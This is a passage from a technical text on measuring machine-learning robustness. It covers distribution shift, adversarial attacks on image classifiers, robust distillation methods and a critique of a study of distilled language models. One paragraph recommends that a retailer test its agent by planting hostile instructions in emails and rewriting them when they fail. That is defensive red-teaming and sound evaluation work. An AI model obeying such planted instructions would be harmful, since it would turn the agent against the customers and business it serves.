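In practice, the results are often much more regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and tested each on ordinary and shifted images. They plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ordinary ones, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. Accuracy on ordinary images explained 99.6% of the variation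 in ImageNet-V2 accuracy across 219 models, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

The line makes it possible to ask whether a model handles a shift better than its clean accuracy would predict. This is its effective robustness:

**Effective robustness** = accuracy on shifted inputs − the accuracy that the line predicts from clean accuracy

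Results from *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* by Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) provide an example. ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-101 are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over an image. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw information from all the others. After long training, the three scored as follows:

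| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2% | 17.6% |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 19.2% |

A straight line through the two ResNets predicts 8.8 + (1.8/2.1) × 8.8, or 16.3%, for a model with DeiT-S's clean accuracy. DeiT-S scores 2.9 points above that, which is its effective robustness. It is 10.4 points ahead of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, but its higher clean accuracy accounts for most of that lead. A proper evaluation would fit the line to many models. ImageNet-A's bias against ResNet-50 may also inflate the 2.9 points.

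### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and a medical task called Camelyon17. In Camelyon17, a model looks for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was absent from its training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

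Later work found cases in which better performance on familiar data goes with worse performance on unfamiliar data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each many times, stopping after one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse patterns to some extent.

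This can happen when a model relies on a clue that works only in the training data. If cows usually stand on grass in the training pictures, using grass as a clue raises clean accuracy but lowers accuracy on cows at the beach. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation, and proves a lower limit on the resulting error for a simple linear classifier.

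Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these cases by comparing too narrow a range of models. Their own inverse pattern disappeared when they kept only the versions with ten passes and pooled all the networks. However, the pattern was clearest among models they had deliberately trained to differ, and clean accuracy varied little among the ordinary ones. Their results show that a developer who always keeps the version with the highest clean accuracy may discard the one that would work best elsewhere, but they do not overturn the line for shifts like ImageNet-V2.

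### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Several early studies concluded that vision transformers are more robust than CNNs. Bai and colleagues point out that these studies often compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers), with a transformer that has about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, training time and data augmentation (altering the training images to add variety). Liu and colleagues attribute one pair of contradictory findings to different limits on attack strength, and recommend plotting accuracy over a range of limits.

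For a fairer comparison, Bai and colleagues chose DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters, and trained it and ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet. On clean images, DeiT-S scored 76.8% and ResNet-50 scored 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a limit of about a quarter of one colour level, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 scored 17.8%. At the usual limit of 4 levels, both scored 0%.

They then used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers for the altered images:

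| Model after adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | 66.5% | 35.5% |

The transformer's nine-point lead came from its activation function, the simple function that each unit in a network applies to its input, and had nothing to do with patches or filters. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which has a sharp corner, while DeiT-S uses GELU, which is smooth. Switching ResNet-50 to GELU closed the gap.

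On shifted images, by contrast, better training did not close the gap. Bai and colleagues tried different optimisers, learning-rate schedules and augmentations for ResNet-50. The best combination raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 3.2% to 6.3%, but DeiT-S scored 12.2%. ResNet-50 also remained behind DeiT-S on the other two OOD tests.

The AutoAttack comparison used adversarially trained models and the OOD comparison used ordinary ones, so these results don't show that the two kinds of robustness come apart within one pair of models. Another of their experiments does. They pasted up to four small patches, designed to mislead the model, over as much as 10% of each image. These results are for DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods, RandAug and CutMix:

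| Test | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.7% | 76.8% |
| Accuracy under patch attack | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | 56.3 | 48.0 |
| Accuracy on images with altered textures | 7.1% | 13.0% |

The two models have equal clean accuracy, but the CNN does better under attack and the transformer does better on every distribution shift. The augmentation explains the CNN's advantage, since a ResNet-50 trained without it scored only 19.7% under the patch attack. CutMix pastes part of one training image over another, which helps the model learn to handle patches.

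Bai and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage on shifted images to self-attention, the mechanism that lets patches share information. As evidence, they report that a hybrid with transformer layers on top of a small ResNet beat ResNet-50 on two OOD tests. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because they did not try GELU in the OOD comparison even though it had determined the result under attack.

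### Architecture, data and training in newer studies

Newer comparisons suggest that "transformer" and "CNN" are categories too broad to predict much. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add 14 shifts, such as snow, fog and cartoon style, at gradually increasing strength. They measured how much accuracy each classifier lost, as a fraction of AlexNet's loss. The models below have similar numbers of parameters and the same training data:

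| Model | Type | Relative loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | State-space model | 0.574 |
| DeiT3 | Transformer, modern training | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt | Modern CNN | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | Older CNN | 0.790 |
| ViT | Transformer, original training | 0.926 |

A buyer who compared only clean accuracy would choose ConvNeXt over DeiT3, even though ConvNeXt loses more of its accuracy under shift. But as with the robustness ratios for agents, the buyer also needs each model's accuracy after the shift.

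The gap between the two transformers in the table is much larger than the gap between DeiT3 and ConvNeXt, and the two transformers differ mainly in how they were trained. Pre-training, the general training that comes before a model learns its final task, has a similarly large effect. With the same ViT architecture and images, replacing labelled pre-training with a label-free method reduced the relative loss from 0.926 to as low as 0.636. Pre-training on a larger labelled set reduced it to 0.722.

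Rankings also depended on the strength of the shift. ViT was the best of the compared architectures under a mild painting style but worse than others under a strong one. Many classifiers suddenly failed when the cartoon style reached a certain strength. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that these classifiers may have predicted "comic book", an ImageNet class, so some failures may come from the labels.

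Training can matter as much even for one old architecture. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 46.5% without changing the architecture. Partway through training, they returned the network's first layers to an earlier state, and they also used stronger augmentation.

Large studies disagree about which architecture best resists attack. Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models and found that adversarial training worked much better on transformers. One transformer design, Swin, scored above 60% at a limit of 4 levels. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports the opposite for models that developers adapt to small datasets. It covers 1,440 combinations of 40 pre-trained models, two forms of adversarial training, three ways of adapting the model and six datasets.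 With full retraining, a CNN did best on every dataset. A ConvNeXt pre-trained on a large labelled set did best overall, averaging 66% accuracy over clean images, three types of attack and common corruptions.

These findings are compatible because the studies used different data and training. The guide's overall score also gives attacks three-fifths of the weight and includes only artificial corruptions, so it is weak evidence about natural shifts. Even within the guide, the best choice depended on how long the models were trained. After five passes through the data, the top three models had all been adversarially pre-trained, but after 50 passes, the best such model ranked ninth.

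No settled theory predicts these results. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, says that developers still rely largely on rules of thumb and that small changes to the input can make otherwise accurate models fail.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer a partial theory in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, based on a simplified two-layer transformer and artificial data. An attack multiplies the exponent in their upper limit on the model's error by (1 − τ/s)², where *τ* is the size of the attack and *s* is the strength of the useful signal. For example, if the limit is 0.01% on clean data, an attack half as strong as the signal raises it to 10%. They also find that training against moderately strong attacks can stop the attention mechanism from learning, which leaves the transformer equivalent to a linear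 model. That might help explain why transformers lose their advantage under attack, but nobody has shown that this happens in full-sized models.

### Side effects of adversarial training

Bai and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about ten points in both architectures. Its effect on shifted inputs is mixed. Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained models tended to do considerably better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on most shifted versions of ImageNet, several of which contain real photographs or artwork rather than artificially damaged images.

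One explanation involves frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across an image. Fine textures and speckles are high-frequency patterns, while broad shapes and shading are low-frequency ones. Attacks often exploit fine patterns that people ignore, and Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained models rely more on low frequencies. Such a model should cope better with noise, which mostly adds fine detail, but worse with fog or reduced contrast, which weaken the broad differences between light and dark that it depends on.

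Li and colleagues' results fit this account. Under attack, adversarially trained models lost an average of 9 points of accuracy when the images also had Gaussian noise, 30 points with fog and 32 points with altered contrast. Some models didn't fit this pattern, including one that lost 46 points with Gaussian noise. The figures don't include ordinary models for comparison, so they don't show that adversarial training caused these weaknesses.

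Adversarial training can also affect the calibration column. Croce and colleagues found an average calibration error of 21% for CIFAR-10 models trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each colour value, compared with 4% for an ordinary model. Most of the robust models were underconfident, and rescaling their confidence with a single number removed much of the difference. The models trained with the per-value limit were also worse at recognising images that belonged to none of their classes. Models trained with a limit on the total change to the image mostly avoided both problems, so the side effects depend on the attack used in training.

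### Attacks on unfamiliar inputs

Most attack tests use ordinary images, but an attacker can also attack when conditions are unusual. Li and colleagues tested 706 models with the familiar attack on 23 kinds of shifted images, and with six unfamiliar attacks on ordinary images. For CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points in both tests. The accuracy of the most robust model in the earlier table fell from 70.8% in the standard test to 44.5% on shifted images and 35.8% against the unfamiliar attacks.

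Here too, the results mostly follow a line. For natural shifts on CIFAR-10, the fitted line is:

accuracy under attack on shifted images = 0.64 × accuracy under attack on ordinary images − 6.3

A model that scores 60% in the standard attack test should therefore score about 32% when the images come from a different source. Because the slope is below 1, a gain of ten points in the standard test brings only about six points under these shifts. Li and colleagues extend such lines to predict that existing methods can reach at most 43% on shifted ImageNet images, though a new method that doesn't follow the line could do better.

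RobustBench had already reported a similar trend, but Li and colleagues note that its finding was based on only three shifts and 39 models with closely related architectures. Their larger sample makes the trend more convincing and also identifies exceptions. For the shifts with weaker correlations, such as noise, fog and contrast, the exceptions are mostly high-performing models, the ones a buyer would consider. One model ranked 22nd in the standard attack test but 57th when shifted images and unfamiliar attacks were included. Another rose from 70th to 3rd because it withstood unfamiliar attacks unusually well.

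### Which columns to include and what to hold fixed

A matrix for a model that faces both risks should have these columns:

- Clean accuracy
- Accuracy under the strongest attack tried, with the limits on the attacker
- Accuracy on each important kind of shift, at a mild and a severe strength
- Accuracy under attack on shifted inputs, if an attacker could strike in unusual conditions

Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a new training method does more than raise clean accuracy. A buyer needs the actual accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, because a model can score higher than predicted and still perform poorly if the prediction was low.

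For the attack column, the retailer should have a tester plant hostile instructions in emails and rewrite them each time they fail, because a fixed list would miss weaknesses specific to its agent. For the shift column, the retailer can use real requests about products launched after its developers finished adjusting the agent. Hiding hostile instructions in some of those requests would test both risks at once.

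A buyer can compare finished models as they are, because the reason for a difference doesn't affect the purchase. But someone deciding which architecture to train has to separate its effect from everything else. This requires comparing models with the same training data, pre-training, number of parameters and computing budget, and with similar clean accuracy. It also requires trying details such as the activation function in both architectures.

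The optimiser and augmentation are harder to hold fixed. When Bai and colleagues gave DeiT-S the usual CNN recipe for adversarial training, its accuracy under a PGD attack fell by 8.4 points. When they gave ResNet-50 the transformer's optimiser, its training collapsed. Using one recipe for both architectures would have favoured the one it suited better. It is fairer to tune each architecture separately with the same budget, repeat the training from several random starting points, and report how the final version was chosen.

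## Checking robustness after distillation

A distilled student model needs its own row in the matrix because ordinary distillation doesn't control how the student behaves on adversarial or unfamiliar inputs.

### What ordinary distillation leaves out

Let T(x) and S(x) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the possible answers for an input *x*. Ordinary distillation trains the student to reduce this loss:

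**Distillation loss** = the average over training inputs of KL(S(x), T(x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Developers often flatten both sets first by dividing each model's raw scores by a number called the temperature. The student then also learns which wrong answers the teacher rates as plausible.

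The loss compares the two models only at the training inputs themselves. After a small change δ, the gap between their probabilities for one answer is roughly:

S(x + δ) − T(x + δ) ≈ [S(x) − T(x)] + [∇S(x) − ∇T(x)] · δ

The gradient, ∇, measures how fast a model's output changes as each input value changes. Distillation shrinks the difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, but an attacker can exploit the difference between their gradients. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and the usual attack can change each by up to 8/255 of its range. If the two gradients differ by only 0.01 for every value, the gap between the outputs can reach 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or 0.96. A student that matches its teacher exactly on a picture could therefore disagree with it almost completely on a copy that looks the same to people.

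### Three ways to distil an image classifier

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, tested how much robustness ordinary distillation passes on. Their student was MobileNetV2, a network small enough for phones, and their attack was PGD with 20 steps. The students in this table saw only clean CIFAR-10 images during distillation:

| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
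|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 76.5% | 44.5% | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| WideResNet trained with TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet | 84.4% | 45.8% | 92.5% | 5.5% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises a model for changing its output when someone alters the input.

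The second row shows that a student can acquire most of a teacher's robustness without training on attacked images, but the last row shows that this is unreliable. That student beat its teacher by eight points on clean images and lost nearly all of its resistance to attack, which a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed.

On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, a teacher with 28.4% accuracy under attack produced a student with 1.3%. The student's clean accuracy was also poor, at 25.5%. Giving the true labels a 5% weight in the loss raised clean accuracy to 75.9% but cut accuracy under attack to 0.02%.

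Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) brings the attack into training:

**ARD loss** = the average of α t² KL(S(x + δ), T(x)) + (1 − α) × the student's ordinary error on x

Here *t* is the temperature, α sets the balance between copying the teacher and learning the true labels, and δ is the permitted change to an image that most increases the student's error. For each batch of images, the developer attacks the student, records the teacher's output on the unaltered images, and trains the student to match that output on the altered images.

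With the same adversarially trained ResNet-18 as teacher, ARD raised the MobileNetV2 student's accuracy under attack from 38.2% to 50.2%, above the teacher's own 44.5%. This is possible because the loss trains the student to keep the teacher's answer for each clean image when that image is slightly altered, which the teacher itself often fails to do.

Input-gradient matching works on the second bracket directly. In its basic form, the developer adds a penalty for differences between the two gradients:

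**Gradient-matching loss** = distillation loss + λ × the average of ‖∇S(x) − ∇T(x)‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method needs no attack during training, but a gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to an image and may not predict it when pixels change by a few colour levels. Lee and Chung (2025) note in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* that methods which replace the attack step with gradient or feature matching save computing time but reduce robustness.

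IGDM, a newer method, keeps the attack step and matches gradients indirectly. Lee and Chung compared it with ARD using a teacher that scored 57.7% under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 student scored 52.6% with IGDM and 48.8% with ARD.

### Robust teachers that produce weak students

It seems natural to choose the most robust teacher available. Lee and Chung tried 15 teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that this can backfire. These four, which they analysed in detail, all taught a ResNet-18 student through RSLAD, a method that uses the teacher's output both to attack the student and to train it:

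| Teacher (RobustBench label) | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student under AutoAttack | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2021 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |
| Rebuffi2021 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| Gowal2021 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |
| Bartoldson2024 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

The same student scored 46.5% when trained with TRADES and no teacher, which is higher than it scored with the most robust teacher on the list.

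Earlier researchers blamed such failures on the teacher being too large for the student to imitate. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Gowal2021 teacher, with 36 million parameters, produced a much worse student than the Rebuffi2021 teacher did with 267 million.

Lee and Chung's explanation is that the weak teachers were too confident. On images that fooled the student, these teachers usually still assigned almost all the probability to the right answer, so their probabilities contained little more information than the plain label. The student began to memorise its training attacks, and its accuracy under new attacks peaked and then fell by 5.4 to 7.0 points before training ended. With the two good teachers, it fell by at most 0.2 points.

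The last column of the table measures how often the student's weaknesses are also the teacher's. An image counts as transferable if an attack designed against the student moves the teacher's output at least as close to the teacher's output under its own worst attack as to its output on the clean image. Among the 15 teachers, those with more transferable images tended to produce more robust students.

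A correlation like this does not show that transferability is the cause. Lee and Chung have better evidence about confidence, because they varied it experimentally. As they mixed more of the true label into the Rebuffi2021 teacher's outputs, the student's behaviour under attack became steadily less stable. The evidence for transferability is weaker. In one experiment, leaving the transferable images out of training lowered accuracy under attack only from 44.4% to 43.1%.

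The proposed remedy, SAAD, weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If the teacher gives one of ten classes 99% and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.08. If it gives one class 70% on another image, again splitting the rest evenly, the entropy is 1.27, so that image counts about 16 times as much.

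With SAAD, students of the Gowal2021 and Bartoldson2024 teachers reached about 50.3%, compared with 44.8% and 44.9% with IGDM, the best earlier method. SAAD students of another Chen2021 teacher reached 52.7%, even though that teacher is less robust than the other two, at 57.7%. A developer should therefore try several teachers and measure the students.

### Whether the best method stays the best

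Lee and Chung also tested students of the Gowal2021 teacher on OODRobustBench, which combines attacks with shifted images. In the table below, AdaAD is a method in which the teacher helps design the attack, and SAAD-C is a version of SAAD that adds training on clean images. Two other methods, IAD and AKD, scored within 0.4 points of ARD in all four columns.

| Method | AutoAttack | Shifted images, no attack | Shifted images, attacked | Unseen attacks |
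|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAD | 50.4% | 74.5% | 35.4% | 27.2% |
| SAAD-C | 49.7% | 76.3% | 34.5% | 26.1% |
| IGDM | 44.8% | 71.2% | 30.4% | 24.8% |
| AdaAD | 43.3% | 74.4% | 27.4% | 20.6% |
| ARD | 40.8% | 73.9% | 25.9% | 18.3% |
| RSLAD | 40.6% | 75.0% | 27.3% | 20.8% |

The three attack columns rank the six methods in nearly the same order. SAAD, SAAD-C and IGDM come first, second and third in each. Only RSLAD changes position relative to the other methods, ranking last under AutoAttack, fifth under attacks on shifted images and fourth under unseen attacks.

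The methods rank very differently in the column for shifted images without an attack, with seven of the 15 pairs reversed. RSLAD moves from last to second and IGDM from third to last. Some of the gaps are too small to matter, since ARD, AdaAD, SAAD and RSLAD are all within about a point of each other. IGDM's fall is harder to dismiss, because its student was nearly four points less accurate than RSLAD's on shifted images despite having higher clean accuracy (85.7% against 83.8%).

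Lee and Chung conclude that SAAD consistently outperforms existing methods across both types of shift. That is true for the attacked columns, but RSLAD beats SAAD on shifted images without an attack. SAAD-C has the best score on those images and is less than a point behind SAAD under AutoAttack, so it looks like the safer choice for a product that faces both shifted images and attacks.

These results cover one teacher, chosen partly because it transfers robustness badly, and one student architecture. The comparison also lacks a student trained without a teacher. Since TRADES alone reached 46.5% under AutoAttack, all the methods except SAAD and SAAD-C would have scored below it in the first column.

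### The apparent collapse of two language models

Distilling a language model usually means training a student model on text. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on it, so the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

In aiXamine, Deniz and colleagues compared models distilled in two ways. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 samples of reasoning, mostly from its R1 model. The company Deep Cogito used Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA), in which a model repeatedly uses extra computation to find better answers and then trains on them.

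In this table, the scores for Llama-3.1-8B and its R1 student come from the 2026 version of the study. The others come from the version that Deniz and colleagues released in April 2025:

| Model | Adversarial robustness | OOD robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 79.4 |
| Its IDA student | 38.9 | 89.5 |
| Its R1 student | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.8 | 62.7 |
| Its IDA student | 33.2 | 77.1 |
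| Its R1 student | 7.9 | 30.5 |
| *Random guessing* | *46.7* | *50.0* |

R1 distillation apparently destroyed both adversarial and out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness in the Llama and Qwen families. IDA raised OOD robustness in both families, but it lowered adversarial robustness in Llama and raised it in Qwen. Llama's OOD gain is uncertain because Llama's own OOD score was 87.6 in the 2025 version.

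Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the missing on-policy step. R1 and its students split text into different units, or tokens, so their probabilities are hard to compare directly. Training therefore rewards the student only for giving high probability to the exact text R1 wrote. In their account, this drives the entropy of the student's predictions towards zero, which creates sharp boundaries between answers, so a slight change to the input can flip the output.

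As supporting evidence, they compared the models' internal representations on 50 attacked sentences. They took each model's last layer at the end of the prompt and calculated its cosine similarity with the original model's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation:

| Student | Similarity to original Llama | Similarity to original Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| IDA | 0.83 | 0.53 |

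### Why brittleness may not explain the scores

The row for random guessing in the aiXamine table casts serious doubt on the 2.6% that Llama's R1 student scored on the adversarial test. Four of the test's five tasks have two possible answers and one has three, so a model that guessed at random would average 46.7%. Scores below that rate are possible under attack, because someone chose the sentences to mislead models. But a model would have to understand the sentences very well to pick the wrong one of two answers 97% of the time.

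The OOD test is clearer evidence, because nobody chose its style changes to fool a model. A student that could no longer tell positive sentences from negative ones should score about 50%, not 10%.

A response earns credit only if the scoring software finds a label in it and the label is right:

score = share of responses with a valid answer × accuracy among valid answers

If the student's valid answers were at least as accurate as guessing, then at most 20% of its responses on the OOD test were valid (0.10 / 0.5). This is an inference, since the study doesn't report the share of valid answers, but it fits several details in the 2025 results for Qwen's R1 student.

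The student got 0% on two of the two-answer tasks in AdvGLUE, one of the two collections of attacked sentences. The other models' percentages imply that these tasks have 81 and 148 questions. A model that misread the questions would almost certainly still get some of the 229 right. On a third two-answer task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the student scored 44.9%, close to guessing.

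The strength of the changes also made little difference. In the four styles that had mild and strong versions, going from mild to strong lowered the student's score by 4.1, 1.0 and 1.0 points in three and raised it by 1.0 in the fourth. If small changes were flipping its answers, larger ones should have lowered its score more. The student also scored only 38.6% on sentences with just typing errors and extra spaces. These results suggest that it was already failing on unaltered sentences.

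The percentages also show that the models' OOD scores are based on different numbers of sentences. GPT-4o's scores are consistent with the full set of 872 sentences per style, Qwen2.5-14B's with 555, its IDA student's with 628 and its R1 student's with 197. The test description includes no filter that would explain the difference. The evaluators may have dropped sentences whose original version a model failed to answer, or some runs may have been incomplete. Either way, the three Qwen scores are not strictly comparable.

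The length limit could stop an R1 student before it gives a correct answer. In the 2026 version, Deniz and colleagues stopped every response at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning the student writes out before answering. They also set the sampling temperature to zero. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), warns that this setting makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more. A student stuck in a loop would reach the limit without answering.

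The second is answer extraction. The prompts require exactly "yes" or "no", and software then looks for the label, but a paragraph of reasoning may contain both words or neither. The line-break rule that lowered Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points in Berriche and colleagues' study was a fault of this kind. Extraction problems might also explain why the original Qwen2.5-14B, which doesn't write long reasoning, scored 22.8, well below guessing. If so, its IDA student's higher score of 33.2 may only mean that the student followed the answer format more often.

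DeepSeek's paper shows that the students are capable under other conditions. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the Llama student scored 89.1% and the Qwen student 93.9%, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer and a temperature of 0.6. In aiXamine, Qwen's R1 student scored 58.3 on the multiple-choice test TruthfulQA, compared with 56.4 for the original. These results don't rule out brittleness, but a model that can do competition mathematics should score above 0% on positive-or-negative questions, even awkwardly worded ones.

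Another R1 student, based on the newer Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 for adversarial robustness and 86.4 for OOD robustness, which counts against both explanations. If either off-policy distillation or the token limit always caused a collapse, this student should have collapsed too. The contrast could be due to differences in training or in how the testing software separated each model's reasoning from its answer.

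The entropy argument also has a weakness. The off-policy loss, averaged over everything the teacher might write, equals the teacher's entropy plus KL(T, S), so it is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities, including its uncertainty. Entropy collapses only if the student memorises individual samples. That is possible but needs evidence, and Deniz and colleagues report no entropy measurements. Sharp boundaries would also make answers change easily, which would push accuracy towards the level of random guessing rather than zero.

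The similarity figures are also ambiguous. A model's last layer at the end of a prompt determines the next token it writes. The original model is about to write "positive" or "negative", while the R1 student is about to start reasoning, so their last layers should differ even if both would reach the same answer. A comparison on unaltered sentences would show whether the attack contributed to the difference. Higher similarity also didn't go with better robustness among the IDA students. The Llama student had a similarity of 0.83 and lost 18 points, while the Qwen student had a similarity of 0.53 and gained ten.

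The comparison also has no clear starting point or teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Deniz and colleagues say they focused on instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. Some of the gap may therefore come from instruction training that the student never had. The 2026 version lists an adversarial score of 67.2 for the teacher, R1, which it identifies as a May 2025 release. But all ten task scores behind that figure are identical to those listed for "Deepseek Chat" in the April 2025 version, so it is unclear which model produced them.

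The results show that two R1 students failed these tests under these settings. They are weak evidence that distillation made the students easy to fool, and even weaker evidence that entropy collapse was the reason. Knowing the students' accuracy on the unaltered sentences and their share of valid answers would help a lot to settle the matter.

### Checks for any distilled model

Two invented students show why these extra columns matter:

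| Student | Clean accuracy | Valid answers, clean | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 99% | 8% | 70% |
| Y | 9% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

X and Y both score 8% under attack. X is vulnerable to attack and needs different training. 90% of Y's valid answers are correct, so a longer token limit or a better answer extractor may fix most of its problem.

An evaluator should run the same checks on the teacher, the student and the model the student started from. If the starting model had no instruction training, an instruction-tuned version of it is a useful fourth row.

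1. **Clean baseline.** Test the unaltered versions of the same questions that the attack and shift tests use. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is no substitute, because it involves different questions and a different answer format.
2. **Share of valid answers.** Count the responses that contain a recognisable answer in every test, and read a sample of those that don't. Raise the token limit until the share stops rising, and use the settings that the developer recommends. Any score well below the guessing rate is a reason to read the responses before interpreting it.
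3. **Attack score.** Attack each model directly, with the same limits and number of tries. Replaying attacks that worked on the teacher is not enough, since Lee and Chung's results show that a student can have weaknesses its teacher lacks.
4. **Shift score.** Use inputs that nobody selected for difficulty, with a mild and a severe version of each change.

The evaluator should report accuracy both for all responses and for valid ones only. The valid-only figure helps a developer find the cause of a failure, but it can overstate the accuracy of a model that answers only the easy questions. If the retailer distils its refund agent to save money, the figure for all responses is closer to what customers will experience, provided that the test uses the product's own token limit and software. A customer who gets a cut-off reply doesn't get a refund, even if the student model was about to give the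 right answer.

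## Making the numbers comparable

The tests described so far produce accuracies, attack success rates, calibration errors and ratios. Before anyone compares two cells of the matrix, the evaluator has to put the scores on known scales, give each score an error bar and record the settings used to produce it.

### Direction, guessing and robustness ratios

The simplest step is to express every column so that a higher score is better. An attack success rate of 12% becomes a resistance rate of 88%. An agent can ignore the attacker and still fail the customer's task, so 88% resistance is not the same as 88% accuracy under attack.

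Multiple-choice scores also depend on how many answers a model could get right by guessing. If *g* is that share, the usual correction is:

**Corrected score** = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

After correcting for guessing, a raw score of 70% becomes 40% on questions with two options, 60% with four and 67% with ten. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among all the options, so a model that can only rule out a few options still tends to score above zero. It also widens the error bar by a factor of 1/(1 − g), where g is the score expected from guessing, which doubles it for two-option questions. A corrected score well below zero usually points to unreadable answers, as with the distilled students.

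Robustness scores raise another choice, between the number of points lost and the share of accuracy kept. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small language models on AG News, which asks for the topic of a news item. One of their prompts moved the instruction away from the text:

| | Phi-4-mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, instruction next to the text | 81.8% | 73.9% |
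| Accuracy, instruction moved | 47.4% | 41.6% |
| Points lost | 34.4 | 32.3 |
| Share of accuracy kept | 58% | 56% |
| Growth in errors | 2.9 times | 2.2 times |

Mistral loses fewer points and its error rate grows proportionally less, but Phi keeps a larger share of its accuracy. The margin of error on each drop is about five points, so neither model is clearly more robust. Buyers need to know that Phi is more accurate under both prompts. As with the agent metrics, a report should give the accuracies next to any ratio.

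### Rescaling to the best and worst model

Some evaluators rescale each column so that the best model scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Every score then depends on which other models are in the table. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured spread, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy over four prompt wordings. These are results for SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, with the rescaled scores calculated from their figures:

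| Model | Spread | Score among nine models | Score after adding DeepSeek-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.8 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.4 points | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.0 points | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 points | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 91.6 points | | 0.00 |

Adding DeepSeek raises Mistral's rescaled score from 0 to 0.47, although nobody has retested Mistral. Only the best model's score stays the same. Adding a model can even reverse the order of two others when their scores are averaged across columns. Among the original nine models, Llama-3.2-3B leads SmolLM2-1.7B by 0.34 to 0.31 on the average of the rescaled SST-2 and AG News scores. With DeepSeek added, SmolLM2 leads by 0.58 to 0.57.

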